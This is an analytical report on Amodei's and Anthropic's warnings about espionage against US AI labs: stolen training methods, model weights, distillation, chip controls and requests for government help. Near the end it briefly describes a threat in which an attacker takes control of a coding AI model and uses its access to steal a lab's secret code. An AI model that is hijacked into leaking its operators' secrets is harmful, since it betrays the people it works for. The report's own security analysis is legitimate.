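# Dario Amodei and Anthropic on industrial espionage against frontier AI labs

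## What Amodei and Anthropic said in early 2025

Anthropic is an American company that trains large AI models and sells access to them. Its main product is the assistant Claude. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, founded it with six colleagues after leaving OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, at the end of 2020. In early 2025 Amodei and the company argued that leading American AI companies were targets for theft and that the US government should help defend them. They were worried partly about industrial espionage, the covert taking of a company's secrets to benefit a competitor or a foreign state, which for Amodei chiefly meant China.

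### The remark of 10 March 2025

The press picked up the version of this warning that Amodei gave on Monday 10 March 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US foreign-policy think tank. The quotations here come from the Council's uncorrected transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Amodei said, "I am concerned about industrial espionage of the companies in the U.S.," and gave Anthropic as an example. He said that "China is known for large-scale industrial espionage" and that Anthropic was improving its own security. He also said that "there are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code", that he was "sure that there are folks trying to steal them", and that "they may be succeeding". He therefore called more help from the government "very important".

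Amodei presented the attempts as fact and their success only as a possibility. He named no incident, thief or secret. He did not even say that the "folks" were Chinese, though he surely meant listeners to infer it from his sentence about China shortly before. It is unclear what he based "sure" on. A company in Anthropic's position presumably sees some attempts on its systems, but he could equally have been reasoning from China's record and the value of the secrets. His hedge about success is easier to understand, because someone who copies a few lines of code leaves the original in place, and the owner may never learn of the loss.

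Amodei made the remark while answering a question from Mike Froman, the Council's president, about proposals Anthropic had just sent to the White House. He listed three requests on security and three on economic opportunity. He began with export controls, the US rules that limit sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and called them the most important policy for the country's national security in any field. Next he asked that the government keep testing AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons. The third security request concerned espionage, which he introduced as something he and Froman had not yet discussed. He spent fewer than 120 words on it before moving on to health care and energy.

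Nobody in the audience followed up on it directly. Amodei returned to the subject once, when a lawyer asked how AI companies deal with the intelligence agencies. He replied that Anthropic often talks to national security officials when it worries about a digital attack or an "insider threat", and that it wanted the government to make such contacts routine. He spent far more time on chips. He told an expert on illicit trade that, if he was right about where AI was heading, people should worry much more about AI chip smuggling than about gun or fentanyl smuggling.

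Some press reports made Amodei's espionage remark sound more certain than it was. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* says he assumes that some attempts to obtain sensitive information have already succeeded. It also has him saying that AI already writes 90 percent of code, but in the transcript he forecasts that for three to six months later. Pirate Wires, an American online magazine, changed his "folks" to "Chinese spies" who "may already be stealing" the secrets. Ukrainska Pravda's *Anthropic asks the US government to protect American AI companies from Chinese spies* describes AI companies as "almost certainly" targets, which is a fair paraphrase but not his phrase.

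Outlook Business' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Warns of Chinese Espionage Threats to US AI Firms* kept the phrase "may be succeeding". It also reported that Amodei wanted protection for "patented innovations", which cannot be right, because patented inventions are published and therefore not secret. Other journalists did not mention espionage. *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (Fore, 2025) covered the same talk for its forecast about programming.

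### What a thief can take from an AI lab

Amodei spoke of algorithmic secrets. Thieves could also take the model weights and outputs of a frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability), and he discussed both on other occasions. Each of the three would give a thief something different.

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished method that makes training or running a model cheaper or better, such as a change to the model's internal design or a way of getting more work out of the same chips. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei illustrates the value of such methods with a hypothetical model that costs $10 million to train and can solve 40 percent of a set of coding tasks. If somebody finds a method that gives the same result for $5 million, a rival who steals it saves $5 million on that model and can keep saving on later models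 for as long as the method works. The rival still needs chips, data and capable engineers to use the method.

Amodei had talked about how short such secrets can be about a year and a half before his March 2025 remark. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, he said that some of what goes into training a model is "like a one line equation", while other parts are more complicated. Anthropic had begun to share each of its efficiency methods only with the staff who needed it, so that even if many people could leak one secret, very few could leak them all. He said that a company of a thousand people where everyone knows everything is certain to have a leaker and a spy.

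Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. In a February 2025 interview with the podcast ChinaTalk, Amodei contrasted them with the source code of ordinary software, which people can read, and described a model as "just a bunch of numbers". If a lab spends $100 million training a model, a thief who copies the weights can run it without paying for the training, given enough chips. Amodei said that running a stolen model is "not that difficult", but that using it to develop its successor is "substantially more difficult", because its makers optimised it for their own computers and setup.

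Training one model on the outputs, or answers, of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Frontier labs often distill their own systems to produce cheaper versions, as Fox News explains, but they object when a competitor does it without permission. A rival could open accounts with Anthropic, ask Claude a million programming and mathematics questions, and train its own model on the replies. The rival's model would gain some of Claude's skill for a fraction of what that skill cost to develop, even though the rival never saw Claude's weights or learned how Anthropic trained it.

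Anyone with an account can distil a model without breaking in, but Amodei told ChinaTalk that doing so violates the terms of service. He thought people can often recognise a distilled model by the mannerisms it shares with the original, and he wanted someone to develop a statistical test for this. Some companies hide their models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which makes distillation much harder. Anthropic later accused Chinese labs of distilling its models at scale, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a separate heading for illicit distillation.

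### From the January essay to the March talk

The occasion for the essay was DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab that few people in the West had heard of six months earlier. It released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, on 20 January 2025, and by 27 January its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT's, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The share price of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17 percent. Many commentators concluded that DeepSeek had done for a few million dollars what cost American companies billions, and some that the export controls had failed. (DeepSeek remains active: it released V4.1-Flash in September 2026, as Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, mentions.)

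Amodei's reply, an essay about chips, was online by 29 January, when Willison (2025) linked to it on his weblog. Amodei argued that DeepSeek's results fit the ordinary trend of falling costs and made export controls more important. He accepted that the controls had left gaps. Under the first version, from October 2022, Nvidia could keep selling slightly altered chips to China, and the government took a year to stop it. Allen, a policy analyst, told a congressional committee that China bought an enormous number of these chips in the meantime.

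The essay does not discuss espionage, and the only illicit trade it covers is chip smuggling. OpenAI had said it had evidence that DeepSeek distilled its models. In his first footnote, Amodei takes no position on those reports and accepts DeepSeek's own account of how it trained its model. He credits the lab with "genuine and impressive innovations" and describes its staff as smart, curious researchers. The essay does not support the claim that China steals AI secrets. If anything, it weakens that claim, since it describes a Chinese company that came close to the frontier with good engineers and a large stock of chips.

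Theft came up a week later, in an interview with Amodei that Schneider (2025) published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February. Asked about distillation, Amodei again declined to judge the reports about DeepSeek and said he had not looked at them closely. Schneider then raised the theft of model weights, reminding Amodei of his 2023 statement that a state would succeed if it made stealing them its top priority. Amodei now thought it would be "quite challenging" but possible to keep states away from the most powerful models for two years. He also considered two years the largest feasible lead of the best American models over the best Chinese ones.

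Amodei counted on help from the US government, including its counterintelligence services, and from AI models themselves, which he expected to become good at defending computer systems. Schneider objected that the same government had failed to protect a cabinet secretary's emails and the country's phone calls. He then asked a different question, and Amodei answered that instead of the objection.

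At this point, Anthropic did not claim that it could keep a state out. Its safety policy sets security levels that rise with its models' abilities. Amodei described the level then in force as strong but "relatively ordinary" for a technology company. The next level is meant to stop capable criminals and other non-state groups, and only the two above that are meant to stop states.

Anthropic (2025) made its formal request for help on 6 March, in a ten-page response to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's call for proposals for a national AI Action Plan. Anthropic's own summary lists the security of AI labs third among six areas, after model testing and export controls. An early article by Jones (2025), *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, also led with chip controls and testing.

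The part of the submission on lab security deals mainly with stolen models. Anthropic warned that the theft of "even a single frontier model" could seriously damage the whole system of export controls. Among other measures, it asked for technical standards that would keep weights encrypted even while a model is running. Anthropic often mentioned China elsewhere in the document, but here it referred only to "certain nations" that the United States had cut off from computing power. This part also does not mention algorithmic secrets.

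Four days later Amodei presented the same proposals at the Council on Foreign Relations, but this time he described what needed protection as a few lines of code. He mentioned the theft of models earlier in the talk, when he explained why Anthropic's security has to tighten as its models become more dangerous. In the request itself he spoke only of algorithmic secrets. A spy inside a lab might be able to take either. The two threats need separate evidence, though, since a successful theft of weights would not show that anyone had obtained a $100 million method. They also need different remedies, because encrypting the weights does not stop an employee from memorizing a one-line equation and leaving with it.

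## How a few lines of code could be worth $100 million

In August 2023 Amodei told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic calls its secret training methods "compute multipliers", because each is equivalent to having more compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply to train and run AI models. The hypothetical method in his January 2025 essay, which halves the cost of a $10 million model, is a 2x multiplier. With it, a lab could also spend the full $10 million and get a model that would otherwise have cost $20 million.

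In the same essay, Amodei wrote that every frontier lab regularly finds such methods. Small gains of about 1.2x are frequent, medium ones of about 2x are occasional, and very large ones of about 10x are rare. He guessed that the cost of a given capability falls about fourfold a year. If the gains multiply, two medium discoveries a year, or seven to eight small ones, would produce that drop. He told ChinaTalk that in some weeks Anthropic improves the efficiency of running its models by about 20 percent.

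The fourfold figure is rough, and it is unclear whether it includes gains from better chips. Amodei started from a 2020 paper by his team, which put the yearly gain from better algorithms at 1.68x. He thought progress had sped up since then, and he noted that the older figure excluded hardware and efficiency. His own guess therefore seems to include better chips, but at the Council on Foreign Relations he attributed the whole fourfold fall to algorithms.

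### A rule that fits on one line

The Chinchilla rule, which DeepMind published in 2022, is a valuable method that a programmer can write in one line of code. A lab with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between training a bigger model and training on more text. In 2020, a group at OpenAI that included Amodei advised putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. DeepMind found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, so a lab with four times the compute should double both.

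Finding the rule took much more work. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that DeepMind's experiments used about 10^23 arithmetic operations, some 2,600 times as many as those in the paper that introduced the Transformer, the 2017 design behind almost all of today's language models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the rule was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 levels of compute, assuming that labs would otherwise have followed the older advice.

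### Which training runs save $100 million

Suppose a training run would cost C without a method. A method with a multiplier of m cuts the cost to C/m, so the lab saves C(1 − 1/m). The table shows how large C must be for the saving to reach $100 million.

| Multiplier | Share of the bill saved | Run on which it saves $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 17% | $600 million |
| 2x | 50% | $200 million |
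| 10x | 90% | about $111 million |

If the Chinchilla rule makes training 3.7 times as efficient, it would save $100 million on a run that would otherwise cost about $137 million. So a one-line method of the kind Amodei described has existed, although DeepMind published it.

In the essay, Amodei put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's", so no method could save $100 million on such a run. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a method that doubled training efficiency would have saved $15 million on an equivalent run. Amodei must have had in mind larger runs, many runs, or some other measure of value.

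Larger runs are the simplest explanation. In a16z's *Improving AI*, an interview that appears to date from 2023, Amodei said that the most expensive models cost about $100 million. He expected runs of around $1 billion the next year and several billion in 2025. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts the cost of frontier systems at the time in the hundreds of millions. On a $1 billion run, even a 1.2x method saves $167 million, so a lab spending at that scale would have many secrets worth $100 million, including some unremarkable ones. Reusing a method on smaller runs could also save $100 million, but it would take seven $30 million runs with a 2x method, or twenty with a 1.2x method.

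Amodei's essay argues that when a method makes training more efficient, labs spend the same money on a smarter model rather than keep the savings. This suggests another way to value the method, as the extra money the lab would have needed to train that smarter model without it, which is C(m − 1). By this count, a 2x method is worth $100 million on a $100 million run, while on a $30 million run the multiplier must be a little over 4x to be worth as much.

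### What the figure could measure

Amodei did not specify whether the $100 million referred to what a lab paid to discover the method, the training cost it saves, or its value to a rival. The training savings fit best with how he defines multipliers, but that is a guess.

A cost of $100 million looks high for discovering any single published method. At $2 per chip-hour, the price DeepSeek used for its own chips, the computation Barnett attributes to the Chinchilla rule would cost about $60,000 on Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed, and perhaps $200,000 in practice. The most expensive of the 36 methods in his catalogue took less than four times as much computation. But Barnett counts only reported experiments. He leaves out failures and much of the later testing at large scale, and he had no access to what labs keep secret.

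Those omissions could be large. Allen pointed out that DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for its V3 model covered only the final training run, not the hundreds of experiments before it. Amodei said at the Council that labs spend billions on research and other work around their models. If a lab spends $2 billion a year on research and finds twenty useful methods, each has cost $100 million on average, even if the successful experiments were cheap.

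The value to a rival could be much higher or lower than either of these. A company that cannot legally buy enough chips might pay well above the market price of compute for a method that lets it do more with the chips it has, while a company that has already found an equivalent would pay nothing.

### How long a secret keeps its value

Amodei's estimate that costs fall fourfold a year can also be used to convert a multiplier into a lead time. At that rate, ordinary progress delivers a gain of m in log m / log 4 years. A 1.2x method, the common kind of secret, therefore puts its owner about seven weeks ahead, a 2x method six months and a 10x method about 20 months.

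Nobody knows the yearly rate well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate of two- to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses models' test results, training compute and release dates to estimate a rate of about sixfold, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. Its central estimate for the models with the best algorithms at each point in time is ninefold.

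Anson Ho reviewed such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026 and found that they ranged from 1.1x to 300x a year. His best guess was tenfold, and he thought it 80 percent likely that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. He conceded that one of his own papers might have overstated the growth rate by up to a factor of nine. A 2x secret would be worth 3.6 months instead of six if the rate were tenfold a year, and a year if it were twofold.

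A rival may also find the same method on its own. Amodei expected American labs to soon make gains similar to DeepSeek's without copying, because they were on the same trend. DeepSeek, in turn, had just caught up with OpenAI. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and showed users only the final answers. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which Amodei judged to have essentially replicated o1. If DeepSeek did this without stolen help, as he assumed in the essay, OpenAI's secrecy delayed its rival very little. Amodei thought rivals could catch up this quickly only temporarily, while the new kind of training was still cheap enough for several companies to make quick gains.

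A theft therefore saves a rival money only on runs it starts before it would have found the method anyway. Suppose a rival would discover a method that halves training costs in six months. Stealing it today would save the rival $100 million on a $200 million run planned before then, but nothing on a run planned for month seven.

### Where the gains come from

The idea that a few lines of code could be worth $100 million assumes that individual algorithms matter a great deal. One study found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later tested individual improvements from that period. They trained small models, removed or replaced one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same quality. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. Multiplying the separate gains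 predicted a 21.7x reduction, but the team measured only 7.9x when it combined the changes. Similarly, a stolen method that made its owner's training twice as efficient may help a thief less if the thief already uses other methods that fix the same problem.

The team then trained models of different sizes and found that the gain from one change, the switch from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one word at a time) to the Transformer, grew with compute. Modern Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at a modest level of quality and 29 times as efficient at a higher level. When the team extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to an early Transformer accounted for a 352-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, that switch and the Chinchilla rule together make up 88 percent of the progress the team could explain.

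So a few short ideas can be worth a great deal, though most are worth little. But the paper extrapolates a long way from its experiments, whose largest models had 29 million weights, far fewer than frontier models have. Ho objected that an earlier version projected its results across five orders of magnitude of compute, and the revised version still projects them nearly as far.

A good deal of progress also comes from better training data. Patel and Han tested this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). They took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient, or 1.24x a year. Millidge had already written, from practical experience, in *Most Algorithmic Progress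 is Data Progress* (2025) that better data dwarfs the impact of most algorithmic improvements.

Patel and Han warn that data may matter less for large models, and that many new methods mainly served to stop large training runs from breaking down. But if their result holds even partly at the frontier, a lab's most valuable asset may often be a huge, carefully filtered collection of text. A spy could not memorize the collection, although the filtering rule might be short.

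### What a thief needs besides the code

A rival can learn many methods from published research. Barnett catalogued 17 methods in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. The other twelve came from elsewhere and were all published. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traced the origins of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set quality as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants made training 31 times faster. Ideas imported from existing research gave a 6.7x speedup, adapted ideas 3.0x and new inventions 1.6x. Amodei was worried about unpublished methods, and neither source can show how quickly those spread.

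Employees who leave a lab can take its unpublished methods with them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that thousands of people had access to the labs' most important secrets and that some talked about them at parties in San Francisco. He wrote that a Chinese lab could offer any of them $100 million to change sides. He still thought the labs could protect their secrets, because perhaps only dozens of people need to know how a given method works in detail. He compared the labs to quantitative trading firms, which keep their edge even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

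A recruit is probably more useful than a stolen file, because the recruit also knows how to make the method work. Results depend heavily on settings such as how fast the model learns and how much text it processes at once. Patel and Han call choosing these settings "a fine art". Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer using one older training procedure with more than 128 examples at a time. Someone who copies a good line of code into a system with the wrong settings may see no gain.

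On the other hand, the thief knows that the line works. That knowledge is valuable because a method that helps a lot in large training runs can seem to help only a little in small ones, and Gundlach and colleagues think some could even look harmful. A lab may have to use a lot of compute to find out which of its ideas are worth keeping. The thief can skip those tests and keep adjusting the settings until the method works.

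The thief then needs enough chips to benefit. If a method gives a 2x gain on a $1 billion run but only 1.1x on a $10 million run, a small lab gains little by stealing it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help a lab at all if it lacks the compute to use them. This limit would matter little to a company like DeepSeek, which Amodei thought had spent about $1 billion on chips.

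### Are secrets worth more than chips?

Aschenbrenner thought labs should protect algorithmic secrets years before model weights need the same level of protection. A thief who took the weights of GPT-4 would have a system that was soon out of date, while the labs were already developing the methods for far more powerful ones. He expected these methods to improve efficiency by about 3.2x a year, so that within a few years they could be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. He estimated that export controls raised the cost of compute for Chinese labs perhaps threefold, and concluded that leaks of algorithms were "a much bigger deal" than the controls.

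The comparison is somewhat lopsided because he compares several years of secrets from every American lab with the effect of chip controls at one moment. At the rate he gives, a tenfold advantage takes two years to build up. He also assumed that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets, whereas Amodei said DeepSeek-V3 performed close to American models only seven to ten months older.

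Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) puts compute first, describing algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". They are a function of compute because a lab with more chips can run more experiments and so discover more methods. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) makes the same argument about American companies' advantage.

Barnett's catalogue is evidence against this. About half of the methods in it could have been discovered with eight or fewer H100 chips, and he concluded that export controls were unlikely to slow a rival's algorithmic progress. He did not weigh the methods by value, but doing so would not clearly support Anthropic's claim. The Chinchilla rule was among the methods that took a lot of computation to discover, but the Transformer, the most valuable method, came from experiments on a single machine with eight older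 chips. Anthropic's claim may fit the present better than the past. The computation used to develop a typical new method was growing about 2.5x a year, and Barnett expected the median method of 2028 to need around 1,000 H100s.

The word "multiplier" is easier to defend than "not a substitute". Suppose an American lab has ten times the compute of a Chinese rival and a secret method that doubles what it gets from that compute, so its effective lead is twentyfold. If the rival steals the method, the lead falls to tenfold. The theft helps the rival as much as doubling its chips would, so in that sense the method does substitute for chips. It can't close the remaining gap, because the American lab still has the method too.

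Secrets are also more important to protect if, as Anthropic believes, discovering new methods takes a lot of compute. If a lab needs many chips to find a method and fewer to use it, a rival with few chips gains most from theft, because it can skip the experiments it doesn't have enough chips to run.

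## Why Anthropic wants government help to protect AI labs

Anthropic's case for government help depends on four claims: that America needs a lead over China in AI, that access to chips determines who leads, that theft can undo the controls on chips, and that no company can keep out a determined state alone. Amodei and Anthropic made these claims in different places, and each needs a separate test.

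### Why a lead would matter

In his January 2025 essay, Amodei wrote that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He described two worlds that could follow. In a "bipolar" world, both the United States and China have such AI. Amodei thought China could pull ahead even if the two countries started out equal, because it could put more talent and money into military uses and has a large industrial base. In a "unipolar" world, only the United States and its allies have such AI. Because AI systems can help build better ones, he thought these countries might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

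A week later he gave ChinaTalk another reason. If the United States and China are level, neither can slow down to make its AI safe without falling behind. If the United States is two years ahead, the largest lead he thought feasible, it could spend six months of that time on safety and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan "may be futile". He also doubted that the two governments would agree to slow down together without much stronger evidence of danger than anyone had at the time.

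These reasons are in tension, since a country that hopes to make a short lead permanent has a motive not to give up six months of it. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, also doubts the military argument. In *The Race to What?* (2026), he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in one model would become military domination, and why factories, energy and alliances would no longer matter.

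The closest Amodei comes to a reply is his claim that AI would speed up work on everything else, including weapons. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, though three years is longer than the largest lead he had thought possible.

The safety argument also depends on how long the American lead lasts. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead would allow without an agreement with China. In its May 2026 paper *2028*, Anthropic estimated the existing lead at "at least several months" and thought better policy could extend it to 12 to 24 months. Six months of safety work might use up the entire existing lead.

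### Why chips would decide it

Amodei thought that AI of this kind would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars. He was sure that several American companies would have them in 2026 and 2027, but thought it was uncertain whether China would. Nvidia counters that export limits only create customers for its Chinese rival Huawei. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but that this would be too late to matter because the critical period would end by 2030 at the latest.

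Anthropic has kept to this view. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, called access to chips and the tools to make them the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic later cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

China has other ways to get chips, though. The same Anthropic paper mentions a US prosecution over $2.5 billion worth of servers that smugglers allegedly diverted to China. It also cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which is legal because the rules cover chip sales, not remote access. Amodei had written only that "well-enforced" controls would work, so these cases don't refute him, but they make his condition look hard to meet.

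### What theft does to chip controls

In its March 2025 submission, Anthropic argued that export controls give thieves a second reason to steal American models. The models are already worth billions, and stealing one would also give certain countries the benefit of computing power they cannot buy. Anthropic therefore warned about the loss of even a single model.

A thief who steals a model's weights doesn't need chips to train it, but the number of chips the thief has still limits how much work the model can do. Amodei often describes powerful AI as a country of geniuses in a data centre, and told ChinaTalk to imagine ten million of them. Suppose an American lab needs a million chips to run them all. A thief with 50,000 equally good chips, about what DeepSeek reportedly had, could run 500,000 geniuses, which is a twentieth of the American number but still a very large research staff.

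Stealing a model's weights also gives the thief only one model. Amodei made a similar point about Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Renting worried him less than owning because the United States can cut off access, after which a company keeps the models it has trained but cannot go on making "model after model". By the same reasoning, stolen weights are a smaller loss than a large shipment of chips. They also lose value quickly. Amodei's guess is that costs fall fourfold each year, so a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $250 million in a year.

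Amodei may have conceded too much when he said that stolen weights are hard to build on. A thief could use the stolen model to generate any amount of training data, and its owner couldn't stop this by closing an account. The thief could also use the model for AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because models were increasingly helping to build their successors. If he is right, Anthropic's warning about a single stolen model is more plausible now than it was in March 2025.

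The theft of an algorithmic secret weakens chip controls in a different way. Amodei is confident in the controls partly because large shipments are hard to hide. In the January essay, he wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion hardly can, and that a million chips may be physically hard to smuggle. Stealing a method involves no shipment that customs officers could find. If the method doubles the efficiency of training, it gives a company with 50,000 chips about the same benefit as smuggling in 50,000 more, and a company with a million chips the benefit of another million.

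Amodei wrote in the essay that well-enforced export controls are "the only thing" that can keep millions of chips from China. Espionage doesn't contradict this, since stolen code does not deliver chips. But he concluded from it that the controls are the most important factor in whether the world becomes unipolar or bipolar, and that conclusion depends on how many chips China needs, which stolen methods could reduce. Suppose powerful AI takes a million chips with the best American methods, and Chinese methods are half as efficient. The controls then have to keep China below two million chips, or below one million if a spy steals the American methods.

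So chip controls work better when labs keep their secrets. The controls also make theft less harmful, because China can do less with what it steals if it has few chips. That is why Amodei's own reasoning would favour the controls if he had to choose between them and lab security.

### Can a company keep out a state?

In August 2023, when Amodei still thought that a determined state would succeed, he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic had the more modest aim of making an attack on the company cost more than training one's own model. That aim is sensible for weights, although it requires more security as models become more expensive. It is much harder to meet for a method that an employee can remember, because a bribe may cost far less than a training run.

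By February 2025, when he spoke to ChinaTalk, Amodei was more hopeful, provided the government helped. But Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, included defence against states only at its top two security levels. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it moved up to the level just below those, which covers only non-state attackers.

Anthropic loosened the policy in February 2026 by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). Anthropic can now move on to a more capable model even if it has not secured the last one against states.

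There is therefore a case for securing labs before they push the frontier further, and Amodei's argument about the lead supports it. A better American model does not lengthen the lead if Chinese spies can copy it. It may even shorten the lead by giving China a system that Chinese labs could not have built. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first. This addresses the case for stopping, but not the case for waiting until security has caught up.

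He has moved somewhat towards the second group. Lifland reports that Part 2 favours blocking the training or deployment of models above certain ability thresholds unless safety and security improve along with them. Lifland would prefer to cap the compute that labs spend on AI research, partly because nobody can yet measure risk well enough to settle disputes over individual models.

### The eight requests

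In March 2025 Anthropic asked the administration for eight measures to improve the security of AI labs, four of which concerned intelligence. Anthropic wanted classified and unclassified channels through which labs and intelligence agencies could warn each other of threats, and joint work with those agencies and their closest foreign partners to monitor what adversaries can do. It also wanted the agencies to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority, and faster security clearances for people in industry.

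Anthropic also asked NIST, the US standards agency, for digital and physical security standards designed for the computer clusters that train and run models, and for standards for "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted while a chip is processing it. It asked the government to reward secure companies when buying AI, and to study what security may be needed for "highly agentic" models, which carry out long tasks on their own.

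The requests would do more for weights than for the few lines of code that Amodei spoke of four days later:

| Request | Protects a few lines of code? | Protects weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings and clearances | Yes, if a warning exposes a spy or a hacker in time | Yes, in the same way |
| Monitoring of foreign AI projects | Mostly reveals a theft afterwards | Mostly reveals a theft afterwards |
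| Standards for clusters | Partly: they guard files but not memories | Yes |
| Confidential computing | Hardly, since staff have to read the code | Yes |
| Rewards in government purchasing | Depends on the standards | Depends on the standards |
| Study of agentic models | Possibly | Possibly |

The study looks more useful now. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that AI models write most of the code at major AI companies. A model doing this work needs access to the code, including the secret parts, so an attacker who gains control of it may be able to steal those secrets without bribing anyone.

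None of the eight requests deals directly with the employee who learns a method and leaves. Anthropic mainly defends against this by sharing each secret only with the staff who need it. A warning from an intelligence agency about a particular employee could help, and Amodei mentioned "insider threats" at the Council on Foreign Relations. But a search for insider threats can easily narrow to Chinese employees.

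In the ChinaTalk interview, Schneider said he had heard a great deal of Mandarin at a leading AI conference, and asked what Amodei would tell Chinese students in the West who wondered why they should work for him. Amodei replied that he objected to authoritarian government, and that the conflict was not between Chinese and American people. He said Anthropic had "no beef with talented researchers and engineers" anywhere. His first hope was that DeepSeek's engineers would come to work in the United States, at Anthropic or another company.

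The reply is welcoming, but it doesn't describe a procedure. The government generally gives clearances only to US citizens, so a lab that shares threat intelligence with cleared staff will leave out many of its Chinese researchers, whatever its chief executive thinks of them. Driving them away would also weaken security, because some would take what they know to Chinese labs.

### What Washington took up

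*America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies work with leading AI developers to protect their innovations from hackers and insider threats. It also called for a centre to share information about AI security threats, technical standards for high-security AI data centres, and more intelligence on foreign frontier projects.

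The plan covers much of Anthropic's list. It also mentions insiders, as Amodei's remark about espionage did but Anthropic's submission did not. But the plan contained only recommendations, and its information-sharing centre was for critical infrastructure in general, not specifically for AI labs. In May 2026 Anthropic was still asking for help with sharing threat intelligence among American labs and with the government, which suggests that it had not got everything it wanted.

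By then the White House science office had issued a memo on distillation, and a House committee had unanimously approved a bill on it. Anthropic welcomed both, asked for a law to make clear that "distillation attacks" are illegal, and called the practice "systematic industrial espionage". When Amodei spoke of industrial espionage in March 2025, he meant the theft of code, but a ban on distillation would not protect code or model weights.

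### From asking for help to proposing rules

The 2025 submission asked the government to share information, write standards and offer incentives, but not to compel labs to secure themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed compelling them. He wrote that companies developing advanced models "must have strong security standards that protect their model weights". He also proposed that they regularly hire people to attack their systems and find the weaknesses, and that they work with the government against major threat actors.

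Amodei said Anthropic had asked mainly for transparency because, until recently, nobody knew enough about the risks of AI to write good laws. He said the risks had since grown, and that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model with a striking ability to find software vulnerabilities, had convinced him transparency was no longer enough. He now wanted something like the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe aircraft.

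Another good reason to make security measures mandatory is that a lab whose method is stolen still has the method and may lose few customers. If Amodei is right about the stakes, most of the damage falls on the country, so a company that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security, however good the government's advice.

The proposal gives little detail on enforcement. It would let the government block a model that poses unacceptable risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that worsens the others. Theft is not one of these areas, and Amodei does not specify what would happen to a lab with poor security but an otherwise acceptable model. The security rule also mentions only model weights. Amodei warns that fixed requirements can go wrong, and his experience with Anthropic's own policy leads him to think that requirements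 of little importance could easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort.

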